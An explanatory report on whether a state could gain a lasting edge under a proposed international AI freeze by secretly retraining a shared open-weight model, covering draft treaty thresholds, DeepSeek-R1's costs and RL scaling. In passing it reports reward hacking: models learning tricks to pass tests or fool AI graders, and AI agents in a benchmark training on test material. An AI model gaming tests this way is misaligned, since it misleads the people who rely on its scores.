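# Would secretly retraining a shared, permitted AI model give a state a lasting strategic advantage?

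## What is a shared permitted base model, and where could a secret edge come from?

International agreements to halt the development of artificial intelligence (AI) are so far only proposals. Such an agreement could stop developers from building more capable systems while letting every party keep running the models that exist when it takes effect. A government that wanted to get ahead under this kind of freeze could take a model that everyone holds and train it further in secret, which would be cheaper than building a new one. It would gain only what the further training adds, and only for as long as the others lack it. The size of that gain depends on how developers make models and on what the rules would let everyone else do.

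### How developers make a model

A large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Developers first set the weights in a large training run on general data such as web pages, books and computer code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and some ability to reason, because all of these help with prediction. The result is called a base model. It has absorbed a lot of information but is awkward to use. Someone who types in a question may get more questions back instead of an answer, because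 lists of questions are common on the web.

The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, that the computers carry out. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token, so a model with 40 billion parameters would use 10²³ FLOP on roughly 420 billion tokens and 10²² FLOP on roughly 42 billion. Computing capacity is measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres.

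Post-training is any further training that changes the weights of an existing model. Developers usually begin with supervised examples, which are requests and good answers written by people. The same prediction procedure then adjusts the weights to make answers of that type more likely. The answers can also come from another model. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and it can let a developer reproduce some of what a stronger model does without knowing how that model was trained.

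Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no written answers, only a way to score attempts. The model tries a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A set of tasks together with its grader is called an RL environment. For a programming task, the grader can be a program that runs the model's code against tests. For a mathematics problem, it can compare the final number with the known answer. For a legal memo, somebody has to read and judge the work. The model learns whatever earns a high score, so with a poor grader it may learn tricks that pass the tests without solving the problem. If every attempt at a task fails, the algorithm has no successful attempts to reinforce.

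A recipe is the set of methods, data, tasks and settings a developer uses in one post-training effort. Two developers who start from identical weights and use the same amount of computing can still end up with quite different models if their recipes differ.

Once training ends the weights stay fixed, but performance still depends a good deal on how people use the model. A prompt can include solved examples or ask the model to work step by step. It also helps to give the model tools, such as a search engine or a computer on which it can run its code and read the error messages. Users can also let the model try the same problem repeatedly. Researchers measure the effect of retries with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a model gets 40% of a test right with one attempt per problem. If its chance is 40% on every problem and the attempts are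 independent, two attempts raise the share to 64% and five raise it to 92%. If instead it always solves the same 40% of problems and never solves the rest, even a thousand attempts leave the share at 40%. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, and retries only help a user who can tell which answer is right.

Elicitation means getting a model to show abilities it already has, for example through prompts, tools or retries. Post-training may do much the same thing. To the extent that it does, people who are not allowed to retrain a model can make up part of the difference by using it better.

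### What the MIRI draft would permit

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted the legal text of a freeze. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out the articles of an agreement that the United States and China would lead. Its definition of a training run covers any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, including supervised training and RL.

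What a state may do to a model then depends on the model's age and the size of the run. Any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, even if it only uses more general web text. The draft bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP and training runs for new models above 10²⁴ FLOP. A permitted run above 10²² FLOP requires an advance report to the agreement's technical body, with all the training code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site. It may use only techniques from an approved list. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without permission. Scher and colleagues describe these numbers as best guesses that negotiators would have to revisit, and the technical body could change them later. In its articles on definitions and training, the draft limits each run but has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so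 it is unclear how much a party could lawfully retrain an old model in small steps.

The draft also limits hardware. Any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents must be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Chips in separate places count as one set if they are linked by fast connections or share a workload. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private owners. Scher and colleagues chose this limit partly to fit the training thresholds. Under their assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and chips busy half the time, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

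At the same rate, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could reach 10²³ FLOP, the level at which post-training is banned, in 73 days. Without approval, its owner would be breaking the agreement from the second week on. The hardware limit is therefore a serious obstacle to training a large new model on unmonitored chips, but a much weaker one to retraining an old model.

The lower ceiling for old models exists because of open weights. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a copy, and no authority can recall the copies. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and they expected many such models to be openly available by the time an agreement took effect. They think it is infeasible to keep people from using these models but feasible to prevent large modifications, which need many chips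 for a long time.

A permitted base model is an existing model that every party to an agreement may hold and run. The clearest case is an openly released model. "Base" is used loosely here, because developers normally post-train a model before they release it. DeepSeek-R1, for example, is a Chinese model that owes much of its skill in mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning (RL), and it would enter the freeze with that training already done. A cheater would be adding more RL on top of it.

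Not every party might have access to the same base model. The draft gives parties no access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it. Companies that keep their weights private could keep doing so, and a state whose companies own the best closed models would start ahead without cheating. Negotiators would have to write a common starting point into the text for it to include those models.

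### Plan A

A more recent proposal, Plan A, would let development continue slowly and in the open. It is the central policy of *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group around Daniel Kokotajlo, published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the scenario, describes the United States and China taking joint control of the supply of new chips, tracing the existing ones (98.5% of them, by the project's estimate) and moving them into declared data centres that each side can audit. Companies would keep training new models there under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate, and everyone in the world could use the results. Research would be public. According to the Planned Obsolescence blog post *total research transparency would be nice*, anyone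 could see the training code and designs that an AI company's own researchers see and run the same experiments, including fine-tuning. The weights would stay locked away, even from the researchers. A cheater's problem would differ from the one under the MIRI draft because the recipes of lawful projects would be public, which helps the cheater and its rivals alike, and the performance that a secret project had to beat would rise each year.

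No such agreement is in force. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight schemes for international AI agreements, including MIRI's, and all eight are proposals. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for theirs does not exist yet. Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarize a podcast interview with Kokotajlo. Because there is no record of cheating to study, any estimate of what a cheater would gain has to be based on how current models respond to training and on proposed rules that may never take this form.

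### The edge, and what it is measured against

The edge is how much better the cheater's model performs than the best model the other parties may lawfully have:

edge = cheater's performance − best lawful performance of the others

The cheater's secretly retrained model should be compared with what the other parties could achieve within the rules, rather than with the raw permitted base model, because they would improve that model too. Under the MIRI draft, they could write better prompts, which the draft does not count as a method of making models. They could build tools around the model and run as many attempts as their chips allow. They could post-train it freely below 10²² FLOP, and up to 10²³ FLOP with approval. They might even use a different model, since the draft permits approved new models up to 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models of that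 size more capable, potentially much more, by the time an agreement starts.

In an invented example, the permitted base model solves 40 of 100 programming tasks with a plain prompt and one attempt at each. Engineers in the law-abiding states raise that to 60 by giving it better prompts, letting it run its own code, allowing it several attempts and adding a small, lawful round of post-training. The cheater puts the same base model through a large secret post-training run. The resulting model solves 70 with the same tools and number of attempts, so the cheater's edge is 10 points. Comparing the cheater's 70 with the original 40 would give an edge of 30 points, crediting the secret run with 20 points that anybody could have gained lawfully.

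The comparison is fair only if both sides get the same number of attempts, the same tools and the same budget. Suppose the cheater's model solved 70% of tasks with one attempt at each, while the others needed fifty attempts per task to solve 60%. The gap would still be 10 points, but the cheater would also use far less computing per task, which a state short of chips might value more than the higher score. The effect of a 10-point gap also depends on how the model is used. If a job required five such tasks in a row to succeed, and success on one did not affect the next, the cheater's model would finish the job about 17% of the time and the lawful one about 8%.

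The definition also depends on what the others *may* have, which can be more than what they currently have. If they were still running the raw model at 40, without tools or post-training, the cheater would lead by 30 points. They could lawfully add both and close 20 points of that gap without discovering the cheater's recipe.

How far the lawful side could improve is less clear than the example suggests. The MIRI draft restricts research as well as training, because developers could otherwise get more capability each year within a fixed FLOP limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability has fallen threefold a year. Their commentary extends the restriction to advances in algorithms for running models as well as training them. They also expect that someone may find a new way of prompting that makes an old model much better at something critical,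 and they want the technical body to watch for it. So ordinary skill in using a model would remain lawful, while systematic research on how to get more out of it might not be. The edge would depend on where officials drew that line as much as on anything the cheater did.

In the MIRI setting, the 10 points in the example could come from several sources. The cheater may have used more compute than the ban allows, or a technique missing from the approved list, perhaps one from forbidden research. It may have trained the model for a purpose the technical body would want to stop, such as automating AI research, which Scher and colleagues say to look for in the training data. Or it may have had better data and RL environments than anyone else. That last advantage doesn't have to involve cheating, because runs below 10²² FLOP are unrestricted and unmonitored, and a state with unusual data could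 use one to pull ahead in some speciality.

One common measure of the size of the edge is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a model's original training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement as post-training. A gain of five means that post-training improved the model as much as using five times the compute in the original training run would have. A gain measured from the raw model still overstates the edge, for the reason just given.

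How long the edge lasts depends on the matching time, which is how long rivals need to reach the cheater's performance once they start trying. They may not start until they know there is something to match, so secrecy can make the edge last longer than the matching time.

The value of a lead depends on its use, since 10 points for half a year could be decisive for one purpose and make no difference for another. For the other parties, the critical figure is the response window, which is the time a state has to act on a discovered violation before the violator's gain becomes decisive. The cheater has to weigh what it can do with its lead in the time available against the chance of being caught and the resulting penalties.

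## How much does post-training add, and how much computing does it take?

### Counting gains in training compute

Test scores are an awkward unit for this question. Ten points on a school arithmetic test and ten points on a graduate physics test are different amounts of progress, and there is no exchange rate between them. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain as a common unit. To calculate it, a researcher measures the scores of a model trained with compute C before and after an improvement. The researcher then estimates C′, the compute that a model of the same family would have needed in its original training to reach the higher score without the improvement, and takes the ratio:

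compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Researchers rarely have a full family of models to compare, so most of the estimates from 2023 are lower bounds based on published results. The estimate for Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, is typical. Its developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, and it then outscored GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so on these tests the fine-tuning helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as Toolformer's original training.

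Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above five, and some were above 20. A selection:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
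| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | about 10% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | 1 |
| Training on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | about 0.3% | 1 |

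The gain of 3,900 in the InstructGPT row does not make the model as good overall as one with 3,900 times the original training, because extra original training improves nearly everything, while post-training often improves only one skill. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure, but they thought the overall picture was informative.

Hardly any of this would give a cheater an edge under the MIRI draft. Step-by-step prompting involves no training, so everyone could use it. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computing used for the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1% is 3 × 10²², which the draft would allow with approval, and 0.1% is 3 × 10²¹, which it would allow without approval. A secret edge would have to come from a method that takes more computing or one that the others lacked.

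RL on reasoning tasks, which OpenAI brought to wide attention with its o1 model in late 2024, takes more computing. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates how much more original training OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On two mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to around ten times as much original training. Anson Ho and Arden Berg, who made the estimate, suggest that about half of the benefit comes from the RL training itself and the rest from the long chains of reasoning that these models write before they answer. Generating those chains takes the user extra computing for every question.

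### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI has not published how it trained o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek has described its reasoning models in much more detail, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a raw model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so by the six-FLOP rule its original training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

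DeepSeek first built an experimental version, R1-Zero, with RL alone. At each training step, DeepSeek drew 32 questions from mathematics, programming and logic and had the model attempt each one 16 times. A short prompt instructed the model to write out its reasoning and then an answer, but gave no advice on how to reason. A program graded the 512 attempts for correctness and gave a separate reward for correctly formatting the reasoning and answer. DeepSeek avoided using another AI model as the grader because, over a long run, the model in training tends to find ways to raise its scores from such a grader without getting better.

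The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, then compared each attempt with the others at the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16 attempts) / their standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. It also limits how much one update can change the model and penalises drift from a recent copy of it. If a question is so hard or so easy that all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the compute used on that question is wasted because it gives the model no guidance.

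DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. It tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number. R1-Zero's score with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, so some of the improvement requires more computing each time the model is used.

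R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For the finished R1, DeepSeek went back to the same base model and alternated supervised examples with further RL. The last stage is the closest example on record of what a cheater would do in a freeze, because it applied RL to a model that had already had plenty. Over 1,700 steps, the AIME score rose from 78.1% to 79.8%. The score on a test of how well people would like the model's replies, judged by another AI model, rose from 75.6% to 92.3%. Earlier stages had done less in that area. Across the whole process, R1 improved only modestly over R1-Zero at fixing real software bugs, from 43.2% to 49.2%. DeepSeek had done little RL on such tasks because each attempt takes so long to grade.

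### What the $294,000 covers

DeepSeek put the cost of all this at $294,000. The figure covers 147,000 hours on H800 chips, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, or a little over eight days on 512 chips. The later training took 41,000, and preparing the supervised examples took 5,000.

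That is the cost of repeating the successful runs. It excludes the hours DeepSeek spent first testing its methods on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, using older chips. DeepSeek's breakdown also does not list failed runs, salaries, or the human work of collecting questions and writing examples. It assumes the chips were rented, whereas buying 512 at the 2025 price of an H100 would have cost about $16 million.

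The base model is a larger omission. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of the compute used for its original training. The original training must therefore have taken about 2.7 million chip-hours, which would cost over $5 million at the same price. In a freeze, though, a cheater would get the base model for free. It would still have to pay for the failed experiments, unless it could copy someone else's recipe.

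If the chips were used as fully during RL as during the original training, 3.75% comes to about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The true count is probably lower, because chips spend much of an RL run generating text, which uses their arithmetic units less fully. Either way, the best-documented large gain from RL took close to the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²³ FLOP.

### Many recipes, the same weights

R1 was the work of one team. Cases where several developers start from identical weights help show how much depends on the post-training recipe.

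*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) set up such a contest for AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code by themselves. Each agent received a raw base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100. It had no starter code or training data and could choose its own methods. The contest used four small models, of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests that ranged from school arithmetic to health advice. On an average weighted towards the harder tests, the raw models scored 7.5%. After post-training by the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, they scored 23.2%. The versions that the models' own developers had post-trained scored 51.1%.

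Much of the first improvement is in formatting, because raw models often fail by writing answers in a form that the grading software cannot read. Rank and colleagues found that showing these models a few solved examples raised their average score to 18.1% without any training. Measured from that baseline, the best agent added 5 points instead of 16, and the developers added 33 instead of 44. Under a freeze, 18.1% is the fairer baseline because anybody is still allowed to write a better prompt.

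The developers had large advantages in this comparison, including expert staff and thousands of hours of chip time, but they were building general assistants, while an agent had to do well on only one test. Agents could train narrow skills with a clear right answer with little computing, but not hard reasoning. On function calling, in which a model must turn a request into a correctly written command for another program, an agent brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, against 67% for Google's own version. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the best agent in the overall ranking averaged 5%, and the official models averaged 29%.

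Some agents cheated, which makes the scores slightly less certain. An AI judge flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs for training on test material. Flagged runs received the raw model's score, but the judge may have missed others.

The agents improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, scored 17.1%. Opus 4.6 reached its 23.2% within about half a year of Sonnet 4.5's release. *TrainExplorer* (2026) later reported 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same base models and time limit. The paper's own system, also called TrainExplorer, draws training strategies from a library of more than 300 papers and changes one component at a time. It scored 39.0% running on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which scored 31.7% with an ordinary coding tool.

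At the bottom of the same table, GPT-5.4 scored 19.0%. With the weights, chip and time limit fixed, the choice of recipe made a 20-point difference. Ten hours on one H100 at 40% utilisation is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/700 of the amount the MIRI draft leaves unregulated. A law-abiding state could run thousands of such experiments, one after another, on different models.

Giving an agent better ideas has been more useful than making it work longer. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents that drew on past experience used between 1.8 and 9.2 times as many tokens as the baseline. The extra work improved results on school arithmetic and simple programming, mostly early on. On the 2025 AIME, about 14 million additional tokens led to one more solved problem, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents kept refining their initial strategy,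 even when the task needed a different one.

In the newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that within two years AI models will be able to find an open-weight model and improve it for a given objective without help. If he is right, a secret project and everyone trying to match it will need fewer specialists.

### How RL gains grow with compute

The contests between agents say little about large budgets. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on that question. In most of their experiments they trained a single model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, varied the recipe, and measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The results followed an S-shaped curve. Progress was slow at first, then fast, and then it levelled off:

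gain at compute C = (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, a run achieves 1% of the possible gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 90% at three times C_mid, and 99% at ten times C_mid. Beyond that, more compute with the same recipe and data adds almost nothing to the score.

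Khatri and colleagues used the curve to compare published recipes from DeepSeek, the French company Mistral, the Chinese company MiniMax and a group working with Alibaba's Qwen models, all on the same 8-billion-parameter model. The recipes levelled off at different heights, the highest being 61% for ScaleRL, which Khatri and colleagues assembled from existing methods. Some recipes that did well with little computing fell behind when all were given more.

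Changes to the loss function, the formula that turns scores into weight updates, could raise the ceiling. So could larger batches of problems and permission to write longer answers, though both slowed progress at the start. The programs that generate attempts and those that update the weights round numbers slightly differently, and using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer had one of the largest effects, raising the ceiling of an early recipe from 52% to 61%. Other choices mostly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling, including whether to let some chips generate new attempts while others were still updating the weights, how to average over attempts, and how to rescale the rewards.

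The division is only approximate. When Khatri and colleagues restored older components to the finished ScaleRL recipe one at a time, the ceiling hardly changed, and training mainly became slower. A developer with a mediocre recipe has much to gain from a better one, but two developers with good recipes may reach similar performance, at least if they use the same data.

A cheating state could also forecast how much training would improve the model. In the largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the result at 100,000. A state could run the early part of a programme, estimate the best performance that further training could reach, and decide whether the rest was worth the risk of detection.

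These curves hold for a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. A bigger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth as much RL compute. A cheater confined to permitted base models can use this only by choosing the best of them. If a state builds RL environments for a skill that earlier training neglected, it starts on a new curve, whose ceiling nobody has measured. The curves also come from tests that resembled the training problems. Performance on other mathematics tests rose too, but Khatri and colleagues leave open how well the gains carry over in general.

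*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses chess as a small-scale stand-in for language, pretraining models on human games and then applying RL. More pretraining kept improving results when the test allowed many attempts per problem. This suggests that a frozen base model would limit what later RL can achieve, though chess differs from the work a state would care about.

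The difficulty of the task also affects the bill. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), models learned logic puzzles that required chains of deductions of different lengths. The number of RL steps grew as a power of the length D of the chain:

training steps = a × D^γ

The constants a and γ depend on the type of puzzle, and puzzles whose logical language also included "or", or "all" and "some", took more training. If γ were 2, doubling the length of the chain would quadruple the training. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) includes grading in the compute budget. Checking only the final answer takes little computing but gives the model little guidance. An AI grader that assesses each step of the reasoning gives more guidance, but it has to run each time an answer is graded.

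### The share of RL at the frontier

R1-Zero's 3.75% is an early and probably low figure. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI's RL compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3, its next major reasoning model, and that xAI made a similar jump between Grok-3 and Grok-4. Ten times R1-Zero's RL compute would be more than a third of the compute used in the original training of DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute overall than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. These sources don't give an exact share for the leading models of 2026.

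If frontier developers spend a larger share of their computing on post-training, a cheater has less left to add. R1-Zero gained 62 points partly because it started from a model that had never had RL. A permitted base model that had been through a large RL programme before a freeze would already have much of the gain available in mathematics and programming, where grading is easy. To improve it much further, the secret programme would have to find tasks that the developer had missed, or a way to raise the limit on what RL can achieve.

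### What a hidden cluster could do

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If each does useful work 40% of the time, 1,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 3.5 × 10²² a day. The table shows how long each compute budget would take, with a known amount of compute for comparison.

| Budget (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 H100-equivalents | Time on 500,000 H100-equivalents | For comparison |
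|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 7 hours | under a minute | the MIRI draft's limit for unapproved post-training |
| 10²³ | 3 days | 8 minutes | roughly R1-Zero's RL |
| 10²⁴ | 1 month | 1.4 hours | about eight times R1-Zero's RL |
| 10²⁵ | 9 to 10 months | 14 hours | three times the original training of DeepSeek-V3-Base |
| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 6 days | thirty times that training |

Scher and colleagues' MIRI draft assumes 8-bit arithmetic and higher chip utilization, which would make all the times in the table 2.5 times shorter. RL may well take longer than the table shows, since it uses chips less efficiently. The shortest times are also unrealistic because RL alternates between generating attempts and updating the weights, and a long attempt takes minutes to generate however many chips are available. R1-Zero went through about 650 such rounds, so 500,000 chips could not repeat the run in eight minutes.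 They could run many different experiments at once, which may be more useful.

A cluster of 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices and is some 60 times larger than the largest cluster the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored. A state could instead rent the same capacity and, at DeepSeek's rate of $2 per chip per hour, buy 10²⁴ FLOP for about $1.4 million. It could also use 1,000 H100s to search for a training recipe. Khatri and colleagues ran their experiments on GB200 chips, each roughly as fast as two and a half H100s, so the cluster could repeat all of them in about six weeks.

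The AI Futures Project, which produced Plan A, thinks a state could hide far more chips than that. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the deal, would obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its side of the policy competently. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median was about 1.5 million before allowing for the chance of later detection. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000, or 0.25% of the total.

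The forecasters at the AI Futures Project say their own team disagrees substantially about these numbers. They also argue that a hidden project of this size would advance slowly, because compute drives AI progress and roughly half of the other 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing lawful research. That argument is stronger for building new frontier models than for retraining an old one. At the low end of the range, 200,000 H100-equivalents could deliver 10²⁵ FLOP in a day and a half. A project with that much hardware would probably run short of good tasks and graders before it ran short of compute.

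### What each budget might buy

A cheater who used up to 10²² FLOP would gain nothing that others could not lawfully have under the MIRI draft. That much computing is still enough for useful work on small models, and for the kind of narrow specialisation at which the agents in PostTrainBench beat Google.

R1-Zero is the precedent for RL at 10²³ FLOP. A state that applied this much RL to a raw model could expect to gain tens of points on mathematics and programming tests. If Epoch AI's estimate for early reasoning models carries over, it could also expect a compute-equivalent gain of around ten when the model also reasons at length. A state that started from a finished reasoning model should expect much smaller gains on the same tests. DeepSeek's last stage, a smaller run, added under two points on the AIME. A gain of ten points or more seems plausible on tasks that earlier training had neglected,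 since that stage added 17 points in one such case.

A budget of 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough for about eight programmes of R1-Zero's size, or for one on a model with eight times as many active parameters. The cheater could cover several neglected fields or try several recipes, and the total gain would depend on how many of those fields had reliable graders. There is little evidence of what 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues took about 100,000 GPU-hours, or about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP at the same utilisation, and they tested their forecasts by doubling the compute. Predicting the result at 10²⁵ FLOP would mean extending their curve nearly thirtyfold, and probably to different tasks.

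The cheater's edge is even harder to predict, because the others may post-train too. Suppose training on a new set of tasks could raise a model's score by at most 30 points, and that B is 2, close to the value for ScaleRL. The law-abiding parties get approval for a run just under 10²³ FLOP, and the cheater secretly uses 10²⁴ with the same recipe and data. If C_mid is 10²³, the lawful run gets half of the possible gain and the cheater's run gets 99%, so the edge is about 15 points. The edge is also about 15 points if C_mid is 10²⁴, because the lawful run gets almost none of the gain and the cheater's run gets half. But if C_mid is 10²², both runs are near the ceiling and the edge is 0.3 points. Nobody has published C_mid for a frontier model on the kinds of task a government would want to train, such as finding software vulnerabilities or doing AI research. The cheater could estimate it from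 the early part of its own run. The other parties would have to do their own runs on the same tasks, and they may not know which tasks the cheater chose.

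## Does reinforcement learning create abilities or draw out existing ones?

If RL mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, anyone with the permitted base model can get part of the cheater's gain without changing the weights, by running the model more times on each problem and keeping an answer that passes a check. The cheater's advantage would then be little more than lower running costs. But if RL gives a model abilities that the base model lacks, retries cannot close the gap, and the others would have to do some training of their own.

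### Counting attempts

Researchers usually study this question with pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts. For a single problem on which each attempt succeeds with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a problem. The chance that 64 attempts all fail is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%, so the model solves the problem at least once 96% of the time. Now suppose RL raises the success rate to 60%. The base model needs 18 attempts to have the same chance of producing a correct answer. If each model stops at its first success, the base model takes 20 attempts on average and the trained one 1.7. RL has cut the average number of attempts by a factor of 12, on a problem the base model could already solve.

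An experiment with exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore generate a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and work out how often a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct answers among ten attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

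Retries can replace training only if the attempts are independent and the user can recognise a correct answer. More attempts don't help if the model misreads the question the same way every time. The rarer correct answers are, the more accurate the checking must be. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 5% of the time, 84% of the accepted answers are correct, but that falls to 9% if the model is right once in a thousand attempts. Taking the most common answer, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, needs no checker, but it works only when the correct answer comes up more often than any single wrong one.

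### The case that RL draws out what is there

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The models tested on mathematics were Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. The mathematics problems ranged from school arithmetic to the AIME, and other tests covered programming and problems with images.

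With one attempt, the RL models were clearly ahead. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the models without RL usually caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter model without RL led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves and tested it as training went on, using problems from Omni-MATH, a collection at the level of mathematical olympiads:

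| Training | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

With more training, the first column kept rising while the second fell. A lawful user with a good checker and 256 attempts would solve far more of these problems than a cheater who made one attempt with the trained model. The cheater can also retry, but when both make 256 attempts, the trained model no longer has a lead.

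The pattern did not hold on MATH500, a set of easier competition problems. The untrained model solved 96.2% of them within 256 attempts, and models trained with six RL algorithms all scored 0.2 to 1.2 points higher. Lucky guesses could also inflate the scores at high k, since a mathematics answer is often a number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that the models solved. For the untrained model, five of the six problems they could judge had at least one sound solution. That is a small sample, but the programming results show the same crossing, and a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

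They also compared which problems each model could solve. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. The RL version solved 19, all of them among those 23. The base model also assigned a high probability to the RL version's solutions.

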